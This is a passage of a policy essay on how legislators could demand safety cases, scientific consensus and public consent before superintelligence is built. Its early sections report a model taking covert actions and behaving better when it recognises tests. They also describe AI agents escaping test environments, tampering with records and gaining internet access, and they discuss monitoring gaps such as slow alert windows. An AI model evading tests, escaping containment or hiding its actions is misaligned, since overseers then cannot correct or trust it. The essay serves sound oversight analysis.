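There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a system does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers removed such remarks from its written reasoning, covert actions became more common, so part of the improvement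 seems to have come from the model recognising the tests.

The 3/*n* rule can allow for this. Suppose a system recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide information, so the bound rises to 3/(*n*(1 − *r*)). If the system recognises 99% of three million tests, the developer has shown a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in a million. If it recognises all of them, a clean record is no evidence of how it behaves outside tests. In practice nobody would know *r* exactly, and the tests a system failed to recognise might be those where little was at stake.

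OpenAI now advises developers to track how often a model recognises tests, and to set levels that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers can also make tests more realistic by copying real tasks. If a system can't tell a test from real use, it has a reason to behave well in both. But while testers can copy an ordinary coding job almost perfectly, they can hardly stage a convincing opportunity to take over a country. A superintelligence that behaved well only because it might be in a test would need just one reliable sign that such an opportunity was real before taking it.

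### What a safety case contains

Since neither proof nor testing is enough, engineers in several industries combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument breaks a main claim into smaller claims that would together establish it, and provides evidence for each.

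OpenAI wants companies to do something like this before they continue training their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards high-scoring behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, company procedures and the investigation of incidents.

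The guidelines could be developed into a full argument, whose main claim would be that a particular training run won't cause serious harm outside the company. The table lists four supporting claims, with evidence from OpenAI's guidelines as The Indian Express describes them and the doubts a sceptical reviewer might raise.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward cheating | People and AI agents review the training data, and the scoring penalises exploits | Reviewers may miss the cleverest exploits |
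| Good test results are genuine | The company tracks how often the model recognises tests | The model may not reveal that it has recognised one |
| The model can't get out of its test environment | Strong models repeatedly attack the environment to find gaps | A later model may find a gap that these didn't |
| People would stop an escape in time | Live monitoring alerts staff and can pause the run | The model may disguise its actions or act too fast |

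Several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Those responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. That should help, although the people certifying the evidence would still work for the company that wanted to train the model. The guidelines also don't cover how the model is used after training, which would need its own safety case.

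The supporting claims can seem stronger together than they are. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model tries to escape, a 1 in 100 chance that its container then fails, and a 1 in 100 chance that the monitors miss it. If these are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is one in a million. But a model skilled enough to break out may also be skilled enough to hide the escape. If the monitors miss half of the successful escapes, the chance is 1 in 20,000, or 50 times as high. The July agents broke out and tampered with records, so a reviewer shouldn't treat these failures as independent.

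In August 2026 OpenAI said it had strengthened its isolation and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and that staff then had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. The two steps could take an hour, and the July agents exchanged nearly 600 messages in that time. On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration fault to get past the network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and has since built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. One of its safeguards had been weaker than the company believed, and a safety case written the week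 before the incident would probably have contained the same mistake.

People can also write a safety case without seriously looking for danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found the document full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. A regulator could guard against this by paying a separate team to write the strongest argument that the system is dangerous, and requiring the developer to answer it.

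### The standard for reactors and aircraft

A safety case also needs a standard for what is "acceptably" safe. Russell often compares AI with nuclear reactors and aircraft. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems that could do as much damage as these to meet standards at least as strict. The table compares two existing standards with Christiano's September 2026 estimate. The last column uses the 3/*n* rule to show how long a clean record would have to be if testing were the only evidence.

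| Event | Probability | Clean record needed |
|---|---|---|
| Severe damage to a reactor's core (US regulatory guideline) | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | 30,000 reactor-years |
| A catastrophic failure caused by an airliner's equipment (design standard) | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |
| Irreversible loss of control to AI (Christiano's estimate, not a standard) | 4% within a year | Not applicable |

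Christiano's figure is 400 times the reactor guideline, and losing control of AI would do far more harm than a meltdown. Even if AI met the guideline, the chance of losing control over a century would be about 1%. A legislature that accepts the guideline for one power station has good reason to set a stricter limit for a risk to everyone.

These numbers have different bases, though. Christiano calls his a subjective opinion. Nuclear engineers calculate theirs from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators. Aircraft designers do much the same, because they can't test a new airliner for three billion flight hours before selling it. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a trained model, and often can't say what the parts are. So a law that only set a limit of one in a million would encourage companies to invent the figures they needed.

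Even a mature industry's risk calculations can be too optimistic. By 2011, at least five power reactors had suffered severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in the industry's roughly 15,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out most of the backup generators, which were supposed to cover for one another if any failed.

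A superintelligence may need a guarantee of control even if society has never demanded such certainty from a new technology. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Nobody banned bridges in the meantime, and engineers learned a lot from the collapses. This is a good argument for tolerating mistakes with ordinary AI, but it doesn't apply to a system whose first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct later ones.

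### Showing safety before the system exists

The demand for prior proof of safety also seems impossible to meet. Nobody can test a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so a company that needs test results before it may build one will never get permission. Dean Ball made a similar complaint when he said he couldn't see how research would proceed under the Statement. If he is right, the Statement's supporters are asking for a permanent ban and should defend it as one.

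But a regulator can require evidence at each step. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942, they pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. At each position, Fermi calculated where the radiation should level off, and the team waited to see whether it did before moving the rod again. They had never run a reactor before, but by the final step they had made a series of correct predictions.

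OpenAI has begun to do something like this. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company admits that these requirements slow its releases. It has also accepted the burden of proof for AI that improves itself with no human involvement, which it says doesn't exist yet. OpenAI says nobody should pursue such AI "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. The limits on superintelligence it proposed in November would also require evidence at successive thresholds.

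So the requirement isn't absurd, but Fermi had a theory that predicted what the next few inches would do, and AI developers lack a comparable one. AI companies can predict fairly well how a larger model will score on average at predicting text, but not which new abilities or habits it will have. The "phase shift" that Geoffrey Irving expects would make small steps even less informative. Christiano expects less of a surprise, but he thinks greater capability alone could turn an attack like the one on Hugging Face into an attempted takeover. He sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

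A regulator could borrow more of Fermi's method. Before each increase in capability, the developer would publish predictions of what the new model would be able to do, how often it would recognise that it was being tested and how often it would try to get around its restrictions. If the results were worse than predicted, the developer would have to find out why before going further. Each increase would need to be small enough that a wrong prediction was survivable, and the safeguards would have to hold against attackers more capable than the next model. Such attackers get harder to find as models improve, because the best available attacker may be the model itself.

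Under a step-by-step rule, a developer may reach a level of capability where it can't produce the evidence required to go further. It would have to stop there, but it could keep using and selling the systems it had already shown to be safe. Stephen Fry would expect developers to reach that point before anyone built superintelligence, while Russell's reading of the Statement allows that they might not. The legislature wouldn't have to decide in advance who was right.

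## Judging whether scientists agree

However a developer gathers its evidence, somebody has to judge whether it is good enough. The Statement leaves this to "broad scientific consensus". To turn that phrase into a test, a legislator would have to decide who counts as an expert, what they must agree on, how many must agree and who declares that they do. Those choices can determine whether the same opinions count as a consensus or a deadlock.

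### How worried researchers are

Most of what we know about researchers' opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. The latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Its best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table compares the answers with those from the previous survey, using figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

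| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | About 15% | About 10% |
| Median answer to the question above | 5% | 10% |
| Share giving such outcomes at least a 10% chance | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, with three wordings combined |
| Year by which machines have even odds of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 2042 |

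The median doubled, but researchers didn't necessarily become twice as worried. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. In 2023, about half of those asked one version of the question had already answered 10% or more.

That wording concerned "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcomes. Its median was 10%, while the other versions had medians of 5%, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. This is odd, because a catastrophe caused by loss of control is only one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than all kinds together. Different researchers answered the different versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers are clearly rough. (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the general question to 241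 language models. Their answers may largely echo what people have written, so they are hardly a second opinion.)

The low response rates are a bigger problem. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary by project leader Katja Grace, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. The project found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but this doesn't show that worried and unworried researchers did. At the extreme, if none of the people who ignored the 2024 invitation would have given 10% or more, the true share would be about 4% instead of 51%. That is very unlikely, but a law shouldn't depend on a survey this uncertain. The sample probably also has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it draws on.

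Other groups give very different answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that experts in a forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%, while the tournament's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put it at about 0.4%. Geoffrey Irving compares the chance of extinction to a coin flip, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more. Both spoke in a series of interviews whose makers admit that the sample isn't representative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

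Not every survey of AI risk should be added to the total. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But "catastrophic" included financial losses above $100 billion, which a bad enough cyberattack could cause without anybody losing control of an AI system.

Researchers who worry about AI also don't necessarily support a ban. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers were most optimistic about faster development over the next five years, 34% about slower development and 29% about the current pace. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and almost 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems slowed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and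 catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Opinion may have shifted since 2024, but the samples differ too much to measure a trend.

### How the required share changes the answer

The commentator Richard Hanania looked at the spread of answers in the 2024 survey and concluded that the field can't agree on anything. A quarter of researchers gave a chance of 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* But researchers who disagree about a number can still agree that it is above some minimum:

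| Chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment | Share of researchers giving at least that chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 75% |
| 10% | 51% |
| 25% | 26% |

If a broad consensus means two thirds, these researchers agree that the risk is at least 1% but not that it is at least 10%. If it means a simple majority, they just about agree that the risk is at least 10%. If it means nine tenths, they don't agree on either figure.

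Even the lower figure may be enough to justify a policy response. One of Hanania's readers commented that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance should be handled in much the same way, by reducing the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Another pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict the technology. If so, their low estimates are a poor argument against restricting it.

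### Agreement about danger and agreement about control

None of these surveys measures what researchers think about the question in the Statement, which is whether superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". A researcher who has no idea how anyone would control superintelligence may still put the risk of extinction at 1% because she thinks nobody will build it this century. Another may think the control problem is solvable but put the risk at 10% because he expects a careless company to build the system first.

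In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 57% of respondents considered alignment harder than other problems in AI. Only 20% gave better than even odds that users would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices by 2028. These answers suggest pessimism about control, though a hard problem may still be solvable.

The other evidence comes from expert reports. In 2024 the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* found that no existing technique provided "quantitative guarantees" about the safety of advanced general-purpose systems. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a lasting loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also said that experts disagreed widely about how likely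 such an outcome was. Five months later, the attack on Hugging Face showed more skill at escaping a test environment than many people expected, though OpenAI did regain control.

In September 2026, people from AI companies and critics of those companies co-wrote a more specific warning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

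Their argument depends largely on a quantity they call *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, better AI amounts to a larger and faster research staff, but each further improvement is harder to find. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because the growing difficulty then outweighs the added research capacity. Estimates from past data in three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed the research, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

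A shortage of computing power might well get in the way too, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If their experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't produce an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Chan and his colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

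They agree that an explosion is possible, that it could severely increase the risk of losing control, and that nobody has worked out how to reliably use AI to oversee AI. They don't claim that superintelligence is uncontrollable, and they mention that AI could speed up safety research too. So there seems to be fairly wide agreement that no one has yet shown how to control a superintelligence, but no agreement on whether it can be done. The Statement's wording keeps the prohibition in place until there is a consensus that it can, so critics don't have to establish a consensus that it can't.

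### Who could declare a consensus

No existing body has the job of announcing that scientists agree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, its contributors or the governments that supported it. The United Nations' 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. But the panel couldn't license anything, because its mandate is to inform governments without prescribing policy.

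Three older arrangements offer some guidance.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports what a whole field thinks. Its authors assess published research and give each main finding a confidence level, from very low to very high, based on how strong and consistent the evidence is. Where they can, they also express probabilities in words with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for at least 90%. The panel's judgment that people were causing global warming went from "likely" in 2001 to "very likely" in 2007, "extremely likely" in 2013 and "unequivocal" in 2021. Readers can see how sure the scientists are, and the panel can report a finding even if some scientists disagree. But the IPCC describes a problem and leaves governments to decide what to do about it.

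Drug regulators make the decision themselves. In the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) substantial evidence from well-controlled trials, and the agency often asks a committee of outside experts for advice, which it doesn't have to follow. In November 2020, 10 of 11 advisers voted that the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, wasn't good enough evidence that it worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug seven months later, and its manufacturer, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024. The system also relies on testing a drug on a few thousand people before selling it to millions, which assumes that a failure in the trial won't spread to everyone else.

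Reactor licensing is the closest to what the Statement's signatories want, because the company needs permission before it builds anything. Traditionally, an American utility needed one permit to construct a reactor and another to operate it, and regulators had to find reasonable assurance of safety. Anthony Aguirre wants the same two stages for AI, with licences that make companies guarantee control "both pre-development and pre-release". Governments do this with some of the most dangerous industries, but he exaggerates when he presents it as what they do with every other industry, since nobody needs a licence to develop a new social network.

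The history of reactor licensing also shows how a government can ignore its experts. In 1956 the advisory committee on reactor safety said it didn't have enough information to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit would be safe for the public. The Atomic Energy Commission let construction begin anyway, expecting the builders to resolve the doubts before the reactor started. The reactor partially melted down in 1966. Nobody outside the plant was hurt, but that was lucky, and the commission's decision was unwise.

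A legislature could combine the two models. A standing scientific panel would state its confidence in a specific claim, such as that a proposed system's chance of escaping human control is below a set limit. A regulator could license the system only if the panel had high confidence in the claim, and could still refuse for other reasons. To reduce the pressure to conform, the panel could use the Delphi method, as the study of 272 experts did. Members would rate the claim anonymously, see one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The panel's finding would be narrower than the agreement of a whole field, but a court could tell whether the panel had made it.

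### Whether the test is a permanent ban in disguise

Critics can fairly object that no technology has needed a scientific consensus before anyone built it. If aircraft designers had needed one in 1900, they would probably have waited a long time. Some scientists will always disagree, and those who want a permanent ban could vote no whatever the evidence.

Genetic engineering offers at least one partial precedent. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results might be dangerous. In February 1975, most participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that the work could resume, with stricter rules for experiments that might be more dangerous. The research went ahead although some disagreed. Agreement can also become very broad later. In a 2014 Pew Research Center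 survey, 88% of members of a large American scientific society thought genetically modified food was safe to eat.

The biologists faced an easier problem, though, because they could work with weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Nobody has an equivalent for a superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect that the necessary halt could last decades. They accept that bans aren't usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but argue that societies already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction.

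So the objection succeeds against a test that requires near-unanimity about superintelligence in general, but it is much weaker against one in which a named panel judges a particular system, the required confidence is set in advance, and members must explain a refusal. Such a test might still never be met, but that would be because nobody had produced the evidence. People who wanted to proceed would then be asking the public to accept a risk that the panel couldn't rule out.

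### Whether the experts are independent

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that sell it. In the same interviews as Irving and Nanda, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Some critics have interests too, because they run organisations that raise money to reduce the risks they warn about.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that many of the leading experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction were independent of industry. The AI Impacts surveys also draw on researchers in general, not only those with a public position to defend. Self-interest therefore can't explain all the concern about danger. It matters more for claims about control, because most of the evidence belongs to the companies.

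METR reported in November 2026 that AI development at Anthropic was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version of the report because competitors might have used it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic may have been right about its competitors, but outside scientists can't form a consensus about data they haven't seen. METR itself had access only because Anthropic allowed it.

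Excluding everyone with a connection to the industry would leave the panel with too few people who understand current systems. A law could instead let company scientists give evidence but not vote, require all members to disclose their income and investments, and give the panel the right to see confidential data. Critics with a stake in the outcome would have to follow the same rules.

### When experts agree and are wrong

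In 1954 American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release energy equal to about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing, greatly increased the explosion. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists were among the best in the world, but they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than it looked.

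AI researchers' opinions have also changed a lot. In 2016, half the respondents in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. They gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061, 19 years later than the 2024 respondents did, though either group could be wrong.

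Scientists can agree and still be wrong, so their consensus isn't proof, but that doesn't favour building sooner. If they wrongly agree that a system is unsafe, people lose its benefits until someone corrects the mistake, but if they wrongly agree that it is safe, they may never get to correct it. A panel could make its mistakes easier to catch by listing in advance the discoveries that would change its mind. Its approval should also expire whenever a developer makes the system substantially more capable, because the panel won't have assessed the new version.

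## Judging whether the public has consented

A panel of scientists could find that a system had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping human control, but the panel would have no special authority to decide that the risk was worth taking. The Statement leaves that decision to the public by requiring "strong public buy-in", but it doesn't specify how strong the support must be or which public must give it.

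### Why a risk to other people needs their agreement

Suppose a man loads one round into a revolver with 1,000 chambers, points it at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. Most people would still think he had wronged her, because he risked her life without asking. A surgeon may take the same risk with a patient's life, but only because the patient has agreed.

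Drivers put other people at risk without asking for their consent. Road crashes kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, or about 1 in 8,500, including some pedestrians who never drove. If everyone could veto any risk imposed on them, nobody could drive, fly over a house or light a stove in a block of flats. So a theory of risk has to explain why drivers may impose risks on others but the man with the revolver may not.

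Robert Nozick's answer, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), relies on compensation. A driver can't negotiate with everyone he might hit, but he can carry insurance and pay whoever he does hit. Nozick added that society may prohibit acts that people would fear even if they knew they would receive full compensation.

Compensation fails completely for a catastrophe that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to pay or be paid. A developer could in theory pay people beforehand for bearing the risk. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million, so a 4% risk of death would be worth over $500,000 per person. Paying that to everyone alive would take well over 30 years of the world's economic output. (Christiano's 4% is for losing control, which might not kill anyone, but people could reasonably want a lot of money for that too.)

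In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that people have a right not to have others put them at risk, but that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all benefit from having roads. Even someone who never drives benefits from ambulances and deliveries.

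By building superintelligence, a few companies would endanger eight billion people who pose no comparable risk to them. This could still be fair if everyone shared the benefits, which OpenAI's leaders say they want. But a farmer in Malawi would bear the full risk from the first day, while her share of the benefits would depend on promises she could not enforce.

Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a risk is permissible if nobody could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. This test compares individuals' objections and doesn't add up small benefits to many people. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge those objections before or after the outcome is known. For example, an aircraft will sooner or later crash onto somebody who has never flown. Flying looks impermissible if we compare her death with each passenger's convenience.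 But if we judge her objection beforehand, it is weak, because she faces a tiny risk and gains something from air travel.

Hardly any risk of killing everyone would pass a test of public consent applied afterwards, but some might pass one applied beforehand. Suppose a system had a 4% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise give each person ten more healthy years. Someone with 60 years left would lose 2.4 years on average and gain 9.6, so the risk looks worth taking. But if waiting a decade would remove most of the risk, she could reasonably insist on waiting, while someone who expected to die within that decade could reasonably object to the delay.

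Scanlon also thinks it matters whether people can avoid a danger. If a city moves hazardous waste, warns residents and fences off the route, someone who climbs the fence has a weaker complaint than someone who had no warning. Nobody could avoid a superintelligence that had escaped control, so nobody's objection would be weakened in this way.

Under all of these accounts, a serious risk that people can't escape is hard to justify unless they would get enough in return, though none of the accounts requires everyone's permission for every risk. How much is enough depends partly on what people value, which is a good reason to ask them.

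### What each form of consent can authorise

The table gives five ways of asking.

| Form of consent | What it can authorise | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Individual agreement | A risk to the person who agrees | Everybody else |
| Majority opinion | Nothing by itself, though it can guide a legislature | People who disagree, and those the pollster didn't include |
| Deliberative assembly | A recommendation, with reasons | Everyone who didn't take part |
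| Vote of a legislature | Risks to its own citizens, within constitutional limits | Foreigners, and later generations if the decision can't be reversed |
| Treaty | Risks that the member countries agree to share | Countries that stay out, and people whose governments don't represent them |

Agreement from every person would be ideal, but it can't be a literal requirement. If only one person in a million refused, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide, and any one of them could block the technology for everyone else.

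Majorities decide most public questions, and the losing side usually accepts this because it keeps its basic rights and may win next time. Neither is true if the majority approves something that kills the minority. In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected starting up a finished nuclear power station, and it never opened. A majority that small was enough to reject a risk, but it would have been weak grounds for imposing a much greater one.

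The referendum also couldn't protect Austrians from other countries' reactors, and eight years later fallout from Chernobyl landed on Austria. Similarly, Congress represents about 4% of the world's people, so its approval of a superintelligent system would not be evidence of what the other 96% wanted. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 because its nuclear tests in the Pacific were spreading fallout over them. The court never ruled on whether the tests were lawful, because France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere.

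A treaty could bring in other countries, but under international law it can't bind a country that hasn't agreed to it. Many governments that might sign don't hold free elections, so their signatures are weak evidence of what their people want.

Children make up about 30% of the world's population and can't consent for themselves. Parents may agree to a dangerous operation that a sick child needs, but they can't volunteer a healthy child for a dangerous experiment. By that standard, a legislature acting for children, who have the most years to lose, would have to show that taking the risk of autonomous superintelligence was good for them in particular.

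Future people can't consent, and at best somebody can speak for them, as the Future Generations Commissioner does in Wales. Philosophers disagree about whether extinction would wrong people who would then never exist. It is easier to see how a permanent loss of control would wrong people born after it. The best we can do for future people is probably to avoid decisions they couldn't undo.

### Assemblies of citizens and of organisations

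In a citizens' assembly, a small group that roughly resembles the population hears from experts, discusses a question and makes recommendations. Ireland used one in 2016 and 2017 to consider its constitutional ban on abortion. The 99 members recommended changing the law, parliament examined their proposals, and in 2018 about 66% of voters approved the change in a referendum. The assembly worked well partly because it left the final decision to voters.

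Assemblies on AI have been more modest. In November 2025, an assembly of 40 people in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers also surveyed 734 residents. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI, says report* (2026) describes recommendations to the Scottish and UK governments. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* makes a more ambitious proposal, in which several citizens' juries would oversee AGI at once. Separate juries would cover subjects such as safety and the economy, and another would settle conflicts between them.

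Xiyue (2026) recognises in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies suit some decisions better than others. Forty people could sensibly discuss how much risk a cure for cancer would justify, but they would be poorly qualified to judge whether a training run's safety case was sound. They are also too few to measure public opinion. Even if the organisers picked them at random, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, so 24 of the 40 could easily vote in favour when most of the public was against.

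The New Orleans meeting behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration brought together organised interests rather than a cross-section of the public. The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) described it as secret. The Future of Life Institute wrote a draft preamble, and the signatories included the Progressive Democrats of America and Steve Bannon. One principle in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* comes close to a demand for consent: "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems."

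It is impressive that such different people agreed. But the meeting had no mandate from the public, and a union's signature doesn't show that its members would vote the same way.

### What the polls found

The Future of Life Institute published its best-known poll three days before the Statement. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It described superhuman AI to them as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is very close to the Statement's definition.

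The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop such AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the share who answered "never" at 30%, so only about 34%, rather than 64%, took the Statement's position of waiting.

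The institute also reported that just 5% supported "fast, unregulated development", which was the share who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. Roughly another 11% were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes, so about 16% were happy to let the companies continue.

Pollsters with no stake in the Statement mostly ask broader questions. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel. It did its 2026 fieldwork before the attack on Hugging Face. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked whether AI is developing too fast, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*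 (2026). The firm Public First polled people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for the news site Politico, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

Two other American polls asked directly about AI that is smarter than people. One is in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. The other is a new survey by Bryson Gillette, described in Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

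| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never, about 34% only once proven safe and controllable, 16% by normal business processes or faster |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
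| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Does more AI in daily life make you feel more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally |
| Politico and Public First (IrtaFax), 13–15 September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Is AI good enough now, so that development should pause, or should it continue for major benefits? | 45% to 51% pause, 31% to 40% continue |
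| Bryson Gillette (Mousicos), late September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | Do you oppose companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Which of four options on the pace of development is closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC (Los Angeles Times), published 8 October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slowly? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

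The wording in the table is condensed. None of these polls found a majority for pressing ahead, so on this evidence Americans haven't consented to superintelligence in any ordinary sense. Support for stopping is less clear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, found that most Americans wanted AI to slow down but very few wanted to halt it completely. However, the CBS and Quinnipiac questions covered AI or "powerful AI systems" in general, and someone could want those to continue while refusing superintelligence.

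Opinion in other parts of the world may be friendlier. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries. People can like AI without wanting a superintelligence, but the claim that humanity has rejected superintelligence rests largely on polls from a few rich countries.

### How the wording changes the answer

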